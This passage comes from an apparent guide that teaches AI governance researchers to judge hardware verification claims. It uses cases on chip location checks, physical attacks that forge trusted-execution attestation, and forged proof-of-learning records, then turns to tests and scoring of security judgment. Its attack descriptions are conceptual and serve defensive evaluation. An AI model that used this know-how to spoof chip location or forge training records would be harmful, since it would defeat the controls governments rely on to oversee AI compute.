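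AI also allows another exercise, in which the learner asks a model to propose an attack and explain it. The learner writes down what the attack assumes about the system and how likely it is to work, then runs it to check. This is closer to a governance researcher's job than finding an attack without help, because the researcher usually has to evaluate somebody else's confident explanation. Nobody seems to have tested how well the exercise works. It also needs challenges hard enough that the model is wrong fairly often, and with the newest models, a beginner may struggle to follow such challenges.

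## How can published verification claims be used as exercises?

Published proposals let a governance researcher practise on the kind of claim they will have to judge at work. Other people have since attacked some of the older proposals, so a learner can write down a verdict and then check it against the criticism. Unlike a CTF player, the learner doesn't know in advance whether there is a flaw.

The exercise takes an evening or two per proposal:

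1. Read only the proposal, including its authors' own caveats. Leave later papers and news alone, and don't ask an AI model, which may know what happened.
2. Write the claim in one sentence that names the prover and the verifier.
3. List the assumptions the claim needs, especially those that the proposal doesn't mention.
4. Describe the cheapest plausible failure, with a rough cost, and say whether it defeats one chip or all of them.
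5. Give a probability that the claim holds, and name an event and a date that would settle the matter.
6. Read the criticism and compare it with the notes.

The prediction in the fifth step needs to be specific enough to check, such as "by the end of 2028, nobody will have published a way to forge this record for less than the cost of the training", rather than "this will probably hold". Predictions about secret cheating don't work, because a successful cheat has no reason to tell anyone. Published attacks are an imperfect substitute, since a state may know of unpublished ones.

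When comparing their analysis with the published criticism, the learner should check whether the assumption that failed was on their list. Someone who gave a failed scheme a 20% chance of working, but for the wrong reason, was only lucky. The learner should also check the criticism, because critics make mistakes too.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this exercise improves judgment. It resembles stopping before the "What goes wrong" sections in Anderson's textbook, except that the learner can't be sure anything did go wrong. A learner could start with the 2021 paper on proof-of-learning, before reading what its critics found.

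### Locating a chip by signal delay

Suppose a buyer says a chip is in Malaysia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how officials could test this by timing the chip's signed replies to trusted "landmark servers" at known locations. Satellite positioning isn't a good alternative because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

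The limit of about 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond round trip assumes that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km. The smaller figure is safe only if the verifier knows that the signal travelled only through fibre. A prover could seem closer by using radio links, which carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed, so a cautious verifier would use 1,500 km.

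A circle with that radius covers about 7 million square kilometres, a little less than Australia, but it can still be useful. The nearest part of China to Kuala Lumpur is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, and light takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives an answer within 10 milliseconds, the answer can't have come from China.

An answer that takes 20 milliseconds doesn't rule out a location in China, but it isn't evidence of cheating either, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The method can therefore support an honest owner's statement but can't prove that an owner lied.

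The chip also takes time to sign its answer. If the verifier subtracts 4 milliseconds for this, the 1,500 km limit falls to 900 km. The subtraction is valid only if the prover can't sign any faster. A prover who could sign almost instantly might be up to 600 km further away than the verifier thinks.

The limit applies to whatever holds the key, because signing the server's random challenge requires the key, and nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Passing the messages through other computers can only make the trip longer.

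To conclude anything about the chip, the verifier also has to assume that the key exists only inside that chip, and that nobody can separate the part that signs from the part that does the AI work. Physics doesn't guarantee either of these. A learner's notes might look like this, with an invented probability:

| Entry | Notes on the location check |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | If a regulator receives a correctly signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the owner's chip is within 1,500 km of the server |
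| Assumptions | The regulator controls the server and its clock; the owner can't predict the challenge; the key exists only in this chip; the signing part works only as part of this chip |
| Cheapest plausible failure | The owner finds one firmware flaw that exposes the keys of many chips |
| Prediction | 40% that nobody will publish a way to copy such a key from a current data-centre GPU by the end of 2028 |

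Supporters of location checks accept that the key is the weak point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues for running the checks inside the chips' existing trusted execution environments. It concedes that this is easier to fool than a tamper-proof hardware mechanism, but expects it to deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That is a good argument if smugglers have to fake each chip's location separately, but a flaw in the chips' shared firmware would weaken it considerably. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a draft of the US Chip Security Act bill didn't specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its trusted execution environment.

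This case has no final outcome yet. NVIDIA's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is widely used, but mostly by owners who have no known reason to attack it. Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips in 2025, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. This is weak evidence about whether tracking would work against hostile owners, because Google both owns the chips and verifies their location. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes of location verification exist on NVIDIA's H100.

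The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in November 2026, as a possible part of the annual US defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to comply with the draft: inspections, company attestations or timed signals. Company attestations are apparently statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip. So even if the Act becomes law, the US government might not require delay-based checks.

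The dispute over whether the bill's requirements are feasible is useful practice in separating claims about building a mechanism from claims about its security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this. Even if Foster's account is accurate, NVIDIA said only that it could build the mechanism, not that the mechanism would withstand an owner who wants to cheat.

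An outsider can find real problems by reading only the proposal. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal experience examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman noticed that it allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could move the evidence before inspectors arrived. The Commerce Department could still choose to make the inspections random.

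Anderson's chapter on tachographs is the best preparation for this case. It describes how truck drivers fed false pulses to a genuine sensor, which encrypted them correctly. A reader who remembers this will ask what ties the key to the chip. A course on power analysis helps with estimating the cost of extracting the key. Reading about export controls and the chip industry explains why governments want location checks, but wouldn't reveal the weak assumption. Studying the number theory behind signatures wouldn't reveal it either, because a copied key produces valid signatures.

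### Attestation by trusted execution environments

In this example, a learner writes their notes in August 2025, just before a series of attacks became public. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell processors with trusted execution environments. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), all three companies assured customers that nobody could view or alter protected data, even if an attacker fully controlled the server's operating system.

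Governance proposals often need something stronger, a signed report that the machine's owner can't fake even if the owner keeps it in a locked room and can open the machine at any time.

That autumn, three attacks showed that someone with physical access and cheap, home-made equipment could defeat these environments. SGX and TDX are Intel's versions, while SEV and its successor SEV-SNP are AMD's.

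| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 type of memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers, AMD SEV-SNP up to the Zen 5 generation, and indirectly NVIDIA's confidential computing |

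KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University created WireTap. Researchers at the same two universities also created TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they obtained an attestation signing key from an Intel machine with fully trusted status. With that key, they could sign any attestation report they liked.

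TEE.fail affected NVIDIA's chips indirectly. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running AI workloads without any protection. A learner who had written the attestation protocol as a short program could have foreseen this attack, because a report doesn't show which machine produced it.

In its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel mentioned a feature on some of its processors that gives additional protection and urged customers to keep their machines physically secure. Software updates can't remove the weakness behind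 Battering RAM, and Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that an update couldn't fix the affected part of its current processors either.

But a learner predicting a company's response can't assume that "out of scope" means it will do nothing. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a different attack that also requires physical access. AMD said the attack fell outside the threat model, but released mitigations in December 2025.

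The published threat models had excluded this kind of physical access well before 2025. Chuang and colleagues cite Intel and AMD documents from 2020 to 2022 for the vendors' position that these environments don't fully protect against someone with physical access. Data centre servers rely on the operator for physical security.

Bruce Schneier was not satisfied with this defence, and wrote in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He is right about what many users wanted, since some had bought these products to avoid having to trust the operator. AI governance needs the same protection, because the operator is the prover. But the vendors' documents had excluded physical access, so the attacks mainly refuted a claim that other people had based on the vendors' claim.

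The learner could therefore have got the main answer right without knowing any electronics. Someone who looked up the threat model in August 2025 would have given the governance claim a low probability.

The cost was much harder to predict. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020) that a person with physical access could learn secrets from a protected program. A learner who knew the paper would have expected more such attacks. But according to Chuang and colleagues, the equipment for the 2020 attack cost about $170,000, while their own cost less than about $1,000. A learner who relied on the earlier figure would have greatly underestimated how many people could afford an attack.

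How much this error matters depends on the prover. A state with 10,000 AI chips at an assumed $30,000 each has spent $300 million, so $170,000 would add less than 0.1% to its costs. For a treaty, the old estimate was already low enough to reject the claim. The new estimate matters more for blockchain services that let anyone add a machine to their network, because a hobbyist can now afford the equipment.

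KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, which may be the more worrying detail for a treaty. Shavit's 2023 plan relied on inspectors finding damage to chips, and these attacks don't require damaging the processor. A seal on the server's case might still show that somebody had opened it.

Affected users also disagreed about what the attacks proved. Flashbots, which develops a blockchain service called BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that its live system already restricts operators to prevent such attacks, so its threat model didn't change. The reply is reasonable if the restrictions work, but users then depend on those restrictions as well as on the processor.

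According to Chuang and colleagues, services seem to have started checking since the attacks that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting only processors on an approved list. This creates a problem for the previous case, because a location check that runs inside a trusted execution environment relies on the environment to protect its key, while the environment now relies on a trusted location to protect it from physical attack. Someone has to supply outside evidence of the location, for example by visiting the data centre. Under a treaty, the cloud company can't vouch for the location, because it may be the prover.

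Practice in reading threat models would have helped most with this case, as would Anderson's chapter on tamper resistance, which teaches readers to ask what a certificate covers. MIT's labs would have helped less, because in most of them the attacker is a program on the same machine. Knowing how to check a signature wouldn't have helped, because the forged reports had valid signatures.

### Proof-of-learning

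In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way for someone to prove that they had trained a model. They intended it for settling who owns a stolen model and for checking the work of untrusted computers that share a training run. To check the proof, the verifier repeats parts of the recorded training.

The attacker in the paper is a thief who has the finished model and the training data but no record of the training. According to the abstract, forging a record takes at least as much work as training the model. A learner can copy down this claim and look for the argument behind it.

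The argument is narrower. Jia and colleagues consider attackers who work backwards from the finished model and attackers who retrain towards it. They conjecture that the backwards method always takes at least as much computation as training, but say they know of no way to prove this formally. Their experiments support the conjecture for the attacks they tried, but can't cover attacks nobody had thought of yet.

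Two other details in the original paper should have lowered a careful reader's estimate. One is how much noise the verifier has to tolerate. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small image-recognition network with the same starting point and the same data in the same order. By the end, noise from the hardware and software had left the new model about 96% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. After a single step, the figure was about 0.1%. So the verifier can check only short stretches of training, and even there it must accept small differences that a forger might exploit.

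The verifier's choice of which stretches to check was also predictable. Training took 200 passes through the data, with 390 steps in each, or 78,000 steps in total. A forger might join two genuine records together, leaving one big jump between them. If the verifier checked 200 steps at random, it would have a 1 in 390 chance of hitting the jump. Jia and colleagues therefore had the verifier check the largest changes in each pass, where such a jump would stand out. But they acknowledged that a forger who knew how many changes the verifier would check could get around this rule, and they suggested adding some random checks. A learner who had studied random audits would recognise the danger of a predictable sample.

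### What critics found, and what the original authors answered

The first refutation came five months later. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, pointed out that Jia and colleagues had never proved their claim. Under the original threat model, the attacker could alter the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this and exploited the verifier's tolerance to produce records that passed the check with less work than training required.

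The seven original authors, joined by Congyu Fang, then re-examined their scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They agreed with the critics' conclusion but found faults in the critics' evidence. One of the critics' attacks had failed for both teams. Another worked only because the critics had let the attacker choose how often to save the model, which the verifier should choose. That attack failed when the settings were ten times stricter.

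Fang and colleagues then presented attacks of their own, which took less computation and worked across different settings, even against a verifier who checked every step. These attacks suggest that stricter settings would not save the scheme. The team also showed that a forger could exploit the rule of checking only the largest changes.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure, because a proof would require a better understanding of how training behaves. As partial remedies, they recommended that the prover commit to the data in advance and publicly timestamp the record. In 2024, the research agenda *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed as open the problem of designing a version that resists attackers.

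*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a cryptographic alternative called ZkAudit. A developer commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later ask further questions without seeing the data or the model. These proofs avoid the tolerance that forgers exploited, but they still take too much computation for the largest models.

A governance researcher should also have noticed that the original claim that forgery costs at least as much as training wouldn't have been enough for a treaty, even if it had been true. That guarantee is useful against thieves, because a thief has no reason to spend more on forging a record than on training a new model. But a state that has secretly trained a forbidden model might pay twice the cost of training for a record that makes the model look legal.

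The most useful preparation for this case would have been a cryptography textbook with exact definitions, such as Katz and Lindell's. It teaches readers to distinguish a proof from a list of failed attacks, and to check closely what the attacker is allowed to do. Some knowledge of machine learning would also have helped, because Zhang and colleagues borrowed their method from adversarial examples, which AI researchers already knew well. These are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Courses on side channels wouldn't have helped, because no attack in this dispute involves the hardware.

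### A claim that survived

A good set of cases should include some claims that held up, because studying only famous failures teaches blanket scepticism. A learner who wrote "5% likely to hold" for every scheme would look perceptive on proof-of-learning and trusted execution environments without understanding either. Broken schemes are also easier to find, because researchers are more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones.

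Fang and colleagues provide one. After breaking the verifier's checks, they tested a narrower part of the original claim: that a thief who has only the finished model can't find a different but genuine training run that produces it without a lot of computation. The forged steps in their earlier attacks weren't genuine training and passed only because the checks were too weak.

They first tested whether a thief could arrive at the same model by chance. They trained several copies of a network with the same design and data but different random choices. The finished models' weight vectors were about 71 units apart on average, though each was only about 55 units long. So a thief would have to steer the training towards the stolen model.

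Fang and colleagues then tried to do this with genuine training data in a different order. They checked whether training on any one example would bring the thief's model closer to the stolen one. None did, at the start or after 200 passes through the data. They also tried inventing data, but the changes that brought the model closer to its target tended to make the training go worse.

They concluded that no method requiring little computation probably existed for this kind of network, but warned that advances in learning theory might produce one. The evidence is limited because a single team tested two small image-recognition networks, and several of its members had invented the scheme. But they had just published attacks on their own work, so they were evidently willing to report failures.

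A learner might give this narrower claim a probability of 70 or 80%, and the original claim a much lower one. Writing separate numbers for the parts of a proposal makes it harder to dismiss all of it because one part failed. In the location case, for instance, the speed-of-light limit should get almost 100%, whatever happens to the key. Even if the narrower claim is true, it isn't enough to make proof-of-learning secure, because a forger doesn't need genuine training if false steps pass the check.

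### Finding more cases

Ansari's taxonomy is a convenient source of shorter exercises, because it describes each of its 20 mechanisms and then discusses the weaknesses. A learner can cover the second part. For counting operations on a chip, Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | Main attraction | Weakness to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands of small security blocks across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | Each block is physically exposed, with no protective enclosure around them all |
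| One "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure beside the chip | A single enclosure is easier to strengthen | If the processor fails, so does the whole mechanism |
| The performance counters already in the H100 | They need the least new engineering | Firmware can access the counters, which NVIDIA designed for debugging |

The answers are one author's assessments, so they are weaker evidence than a working attack. A learner who finds a different weakness may be right.

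The easiest way to find full-length cases is to take a proposal that is a few years old and look up the papers that cite it. The related-work section of a recent paper can also reveal what happened, so the learner should read it only after finishing their notes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, outlines the development from proof-of-learning to cryptographic proofs of training. If a colleague chooses the proposals and withholds the criticism, the learner can't see it by accident.

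New proposals also make useful exercises, even though it may take years to learn whether their claims hold. *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) is a good candidate. It aims to let a verifier trust a training run by trusting only some hashing steps that take little compute. It assumes a malicious trainer who can't break standard cryptography but has "full user-level control" of the training program, data, memory and storage. It also assumes that the verifier can see the complete starting state.

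A data-centre owner usually has more than user-level control, since they can also change the operating system or open the machine. The learner should therefore note who runs the hashing steps and on whose hardware. The learner could predict that, by the end of 2028, somebody will publish a way for the machine's owner to produce a false record that passes the check.

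## How can a learner tell whether judgment has improved?

Completing a course on hardware security mostly shows persistence. The learner has probably learned something, but the certificate doesn't show whether they can find the weak assumption in an unfamiliar proposal. Growing confidence is also weak evidence of better judgment, since a learner can be confident and wrong. So is success in capture-the-flag exercises, since an AI model can solve them.

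Professional certificates aren't much better for this purpose. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020) write in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* that well-known exams such as CISSP mostly test information rather than concepts. They know of no scientific study of how well these exams work. OSCP, a 24-hour practical exam in breaking into computers, is more demanding, but it resembles a long CTF more than a proposal review. Sherman and colleagues also suggest checking any multiple-choice exam by trying to pick the right answers without reading the questions. If you do much better than chance, the exam is defective.

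### A test of adversarial thinking

The same team has been working on a better test since 2014, in a project called Cybersecurity Assessment Tools (CATS). Its main product is the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, which has 25 multiple-choice questions for students who have just finished a first course in security. A concept inventory tests whether students understand the central ideas of a subject, and its wrong answers are usually based on common misunderstandings. In other sciences, students who do well in ordinary exams have repeatedly struggled with the conceptual questions in such tests.

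To choose the concepts, the team consulted 33 security experts using the Delphi method, in which experts rate topics over several rounds and read each other's anonymous comments. Experts whose ratings were far from the others' had to justify them in writing. About 20 of the 33 stayed until the end. The five chosen concepts each had a median importance rating of 9 out of 10. The last column below applies them to AI chips, which the experts did not discuss.

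| Concept | Median difficulty, out of 10 | The same skill applied to a verification claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify vulnerabilities and failures | 8 | Notice that a location check fails if the owner can copy the key |
| Identify attacks on confidentiality, integrity, availability and authentication | 8 | Work out that an owner can forward the verifier's challenge to another machine |
| Devise a defence | 7 | Find a seal or an inspection that would stop this |
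| Identify the security goals | 6 | State what the verifier must learn and what the developer may keep secret |
| Identify potential targets and attackers | 5 | Treat the chip's owner as someone who may cheat |

The experts' first answers leaned toward adversarial thinking, and the project's leaders then restarted the process and asked for topics about it. The list is therefore good evidence of what experts consider important within adversarial thinking, but weaker evidence that adversarial thinking is the core of the whole subject.

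### Wrong answers from real students

The team then interviewed 26 students at three American institutions, for about an hour each, to find out how they misunderstood these concepts. The lead interviewer was an education professor who knew little about security and told the students so, which encouraged them to explain their thinking. *Student Misconceptions about Cybersecurity Concepts*, by Thompson, Herman and colleagues, sorts the problems into overgeneralisations, confused concepts, biases and incorrect assumptions.

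In one scenario from *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Sherman, Oliva and colleagues, 2017), a customer called O'Brien causes a database error when he registers with an online shop. The database probably treats the apostrophe in his name as part of a command, and an attacker could use the same flaw to enter real commands. One student thought checking the input on the customer's computer would be enough. But an attacker can remove a check that runs on their own computer, so the shop has to check the input on its server. The student's suggestion became one of the wrong answers in a draft question.

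A governance researcher makes the same mistake by relying on monitoring software that a chip's owner can change.

Another question is about a digital signature. Bob receives an order for shares, signed with Alice's key. After the shares lose most of their value, Alice denies having signed the order and points out that someone called Charlie has been caught forging her signature. The student has to choose the most likely way Charlie did it. The best answer is that Alice gave him her key, because she now has a reason to want the signature to look forged. Of 354 students, 119 chose this answer, while 122 thought Charlie had copied the signature from an older order. Copying can't work, because a signature is valid only for the message it was made for.

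The designers of the seismometer for a nuclear test ban had to guard against the same trick.

### How well the test works

Twelve experts reviewed an early version of the test and 142 students tried it. Nearly all the experts thought the questions measured appropriate knowledge, but the test was too hard, so the team revised it. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for the new version. Of the 574 students who started it, the researchers included the 354 who finished and took at least 15 minutes, roughly the time needed just to read the questions. They came from 29 colleges and universities, and most were computer science students at large public universities in the United States.

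The average student got 11 of the 25 questions right, compared with 5 for pure guessing. Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistently a test's questions agree with each other, was 0.78. People usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8 for a test that determines grades.

Some questions tell strong students from weak ones much better than others do. The researchers modelled the chance of a right answer as

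*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the student's ability in standard deviations above or below the average, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply it separates students. The best question by this measure (*a* = 1.47, *b* = −0.72) asks how a law firm can stop a rival firm from reading the records on its local network. By the formula, a student one standard deviation below the average has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, which is to disconnect the network from the internet, and a student one standard deviation above has a 93% chance. For the least useful question, the chances are 59% and 75%. Many of the students who got the law firm question wrong preferred a state-of-the-art firewall. Earlier interviews had also found that students tend to favour digital solutions even when a physical one works better, a bias worth watching for in anyone who compares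 cryptographic proofs with inspections.

These results show that the test is consistent and covers what teachers expect. Because Poulsen and colleagues had no other validated test of conceptual knowledge to compare it with, the results don't show that high scorers find more flaws in real systems.

A harder test, the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment, is for students who have taken several security courses. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* (2023) reports results from 193 students at seven institutions and finds the test difficult but reliable. Many of its questions include a diagram, a log or code to analyse, which makes it closer to a reviewer's work. One question describes an office computer with a switch that connects it to either the accounting network or a network with internet access, but never both. The question's writers first intended the correct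 answer to be that this prevents accounting data from leaking out. They then realised that it doesn't, presumably because an employee can copy the data, flip the switch and send it. They changed the answer to a more modest claim, that the switch stops employees from reaching the accounting server from home.

### Why one person's score says little

A learner could ask to take the test before and after a course, but comparing the scores wouldn't reveal much. For students of roughly average ability, the score is within half a standard deviation of their true ability about two times in three. The error in the difference between two scores is larger, about √2 × 0.5, or 0.7 standard deviations. To be 95% confident of an improvement, a learner would need a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move from the middle of the class to the top 8%. They might also score higher the second time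 because they remember the questions. Poulsen and colleagues have no evidence on whether the test works for people who haven't taken a course.

The multiple-choice format is a more basic problem for reviewers of verification proposals, who have to think of vulnerabilities themselves. Sherman and colleagues point out that thinking of a vulnerability is often much harder than recognising one in a list of answers.

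The test is meant to compare ways of teaching, where errors in individual scores largely average out. In 2022 the team received funding for such a comparison at the US Naval Academy and the US Military Academy, which teach cybersecurity to all first-year students. The researchers planned to introduce simulation-based exercises and use the test as one measure of their effect, according to UMBC's *Professors Sherman and Oliva receive NSF award to study cybersecurity education*. They don't seem to have published any results yet.

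A separate experiment, *A Study of Cybersecurity Education Using a Present-Test-Practice-Assess Model*, randomly assigned computer science students to four classes taught in different ways. The students took an applied exam before and after the classes, and simulations improved their performance. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of students who chose their own course, but an exam set by the course's researchers may favour the skills students practised in the simulations.

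None of these studies tested governance researchers or asked anyone to judge a verification claim. Such a test would be expensive. The CATS project's funding comes to $21,756 for each of its 50 finished questions, although most of the money paid for other research.

### What experts do differently

Security professionals often talk about a "security mindset", and some employers want to hire people who have it. *The security mindset*, by Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, defines it as a way of thinking that is characteristic of some security professionals and that they believe gives them an advantage in their work. This definition relies on what professionals believe about themselves, so it doesn't give a learner anything to measure.

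Research on expertise is more helpful. Thompson and colleagues cite a classic finding from physics that novices notice the surface of a problem, such as a ramp, while experts notice the principle that solves it, such as one of Newton's laws. Knowledge organised in this way is easier to transfer to new problems. Thompson and colleagues suggest that adversarial thinking plays the same role in security, but their interviews didn't test this.

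Learners can check their own judgment by sorting a dozen verification proposals into groups. A novice might put location checks with satellite monitoring, because both are about where chips are. Someone with better judgment might put location checks with attestation, because copying a chip's key defeats both. HackEd documented that most CTFs don't explain when a technique applies elsewhere, and this exercise also makes up for that. It isn't a validated test, but a learner who sorts the same proposals again after six months can at least see whether their reasons for the groups have changed.

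### Scoring predictions

Learners who write down a probability for each published claim they study can score themselves with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Someone who was 90% confident in a claim that fails scores 0.81, while someone who was 60% confident scores 0.36. Answering 50% every time always gives 0.25.

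Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, learners get the best expected score by writing the probability they actually believe. Suppose a learner thinks a claim is 70% likely to hold. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.21 if they write 70% but 0.30 if they exaggerate and write 100%. Without the squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 for 70% and 0.30 for 100%, so exaggerating would give the better score.

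A score also depends on which claims are in the set. If eight out of ten claims failed, someone who gave each a 20% chance of holding would score 0.16 without reading any of the proposals. Learners should therefore compare their score with what they would have got by giving every claim the same probability.

The bigger difficulty is luck. Suppose one learner reaches the right verdict on 80% of claims and another tosses a coin, and both always assign 80% probability to the verdict they choose. In the long run, the first learner's score averages 0.16 and the second's 0.34. Over a few claims, the first could easily score above 0.25, or the second below it.

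| Number of claims | Chance that the good judge scores worse than 0.25 | Chance that the coin-tosser scores better than 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 50 | Under 1% | 2% |

Improvement is even harder to detect, because most learners start well above chance. A learner who gets 70% of verdicts right and doesn't improve still has a 23% chance of getting at least two more right in a second set of ten than in the first.

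These figures also hold only if the claims are independent, and often they aren't. A published method for extracting keys from a GPU could settle predictions about location checks, attestation and offline licensing all at once. Three correct predictions would then be only slightly better evidence of good judgment than one.

### Marking the reasons

A useful second measure is to have a specialist mark the learner's reasons. The marks are available immediately, whereas some predictions take years to settle, and they show whether the learner was right for the right reason, which a verdict alone can hide. When the CATS team asked students to think aloud during the test, most had difficulty explaining why they had chosen their answers.

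For each claim, the specialist could give one mark each for finding the most important assumption, describing an attack that would work, estimating its cost to within a factor of ten, and knowing whether it defeats one chip or all of them. They could judge the threat model by checking whether the learner considered everything that Thompson and colleagues say one needs to understand about an attacker: objectives, resources, access, capabilities, knowledge, motivations, and tolerance of risk, which is easy to forget although deterrence depends on it.

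A specialist can also recognise a valid objection that no critic has published. Learners who marked themselves against the published criticism would have to count such an objection as wrong.

Specialists make mistakes too. Experts who disagreed with the CATS team's answers usually did so because they had assumed something that wasn't in the question. It therefore helps if the specialist writes down their assumptions before reading the learner's notes.

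To measure the effect of a course, the learner could ask a colleague to collect 20 older claims with known outcomes and divide them at random into two sets, one to assess before the course and one after. Random division makes the second set less likely to be easier. The specialist should mark all the notes together at the end, without knowing which set came first, because anyone who expects a course to help may mark the later work more generously. Ten claims in each set can reveal only a large improvement.

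## How should limited study time be divided?

A governance researcher with 100 spare hours could spend them looking for a security expert rather than learning security. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, supports that choice. It says most people pick up the AI knowledge this work needs much more easily than the security skills. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and people can teach it to themselves, while learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice. People without a security background also reinvent existing ideas. For example, early research on containing AI systems that might work against their users missed useful ideas from sandboxing, a standard way of running untrusted software in isolation.

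At least one training programme selects people on the same principle. *Applications Open AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* asked applicants for at least five years of hands-on security experience but did not ask for AI experience, although *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* counted experience with deep-learning software as a plus. Five years at 1,600 working hours a year is 8,000 hours, while the longest study plan below takes about 420.

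### Why a non-specialist still needs some security

The 80,000 Hours argument is mainly about who should take security jobs. Someone who drafts treaty language has a different job, but still has to choose experts, ask them good questions and notice when they disagree. 80,000 Hours also says people who can translate between the technology and the law are rare and valuable, especially in compliance verification.

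Experts aren't easy to hire either. *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a post by a funder's staff, reports that they struggled to recruit security professionals who weren't already motivated by global catastrophic risks (GCR). Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the whole shortlist of neglected AI security problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. Mid-career security engineers top Chaver's list of people the field needs, but the list also includes people who can write standards and make the case for them to policymakers.

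An expert from ordinary security work will have something to learn too. Baker and colleagues expect security research experience to be especially useful for verification. But they point out that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the verifier on their government's orders, which is unusual in security research. The governance researcher may have to explain this to the expert.

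People who work on verification also invite outsiders to help. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley. It calls for hardware and security specialists, then for arms control veterans, diplomats and people with adjacent skills who learn fast. Because it is a recruiting appeal, it is weak evidence about how quickly anyone can learn.

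### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a novice who remains a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Some of this evidence is easy to misread. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing. The surveys of AI verification share several authors, so agreement among them also calls for caution. Quick, smooth answers may come from mastery of the subject or from practice at debating.

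Goldman also distinguishes statements that novices can't assess because they don't know the terms from statements they understand but still can't check. Learning vocabulary helps only with the first kind. A reader can understand "the owner cannot extract the key" and still not know whether to believe it.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It calls assessing the issue themselves an "extremely unpromising" way for novices to settle an expert dispute, and expresses doubt that they can reliably do so by assessing the experts. This is a good reason not to expect someone to be able to overrule a hardware engineer after 40 hours of study.

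But a novice can often find out what a dispute is about without settling it. Bruce Schneier and the chip makers, for instance, disagreed about the threat model for trusted execution environments, not about how the attacks worked. A treaty drafter who notices this knows to ask whether the treaty's prover will have physical access.

### What each route costs

MIT lists its hardware security course at 12 units, 3 for class time and 9 for preparation. One unit is about 14 hours of work a term, so the course takes about 168 hours. That figure is for an average student who meets the prerequisites and can ask a teaching assistant for help. Someone studying alone will probably need longer.

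In the table, the hours for cryptography, power analysis and claim reviews are estimates, and the last column is a rough rating.

| Route | Hours | Prerequisites | Money | Feedback | Closeness to verification claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
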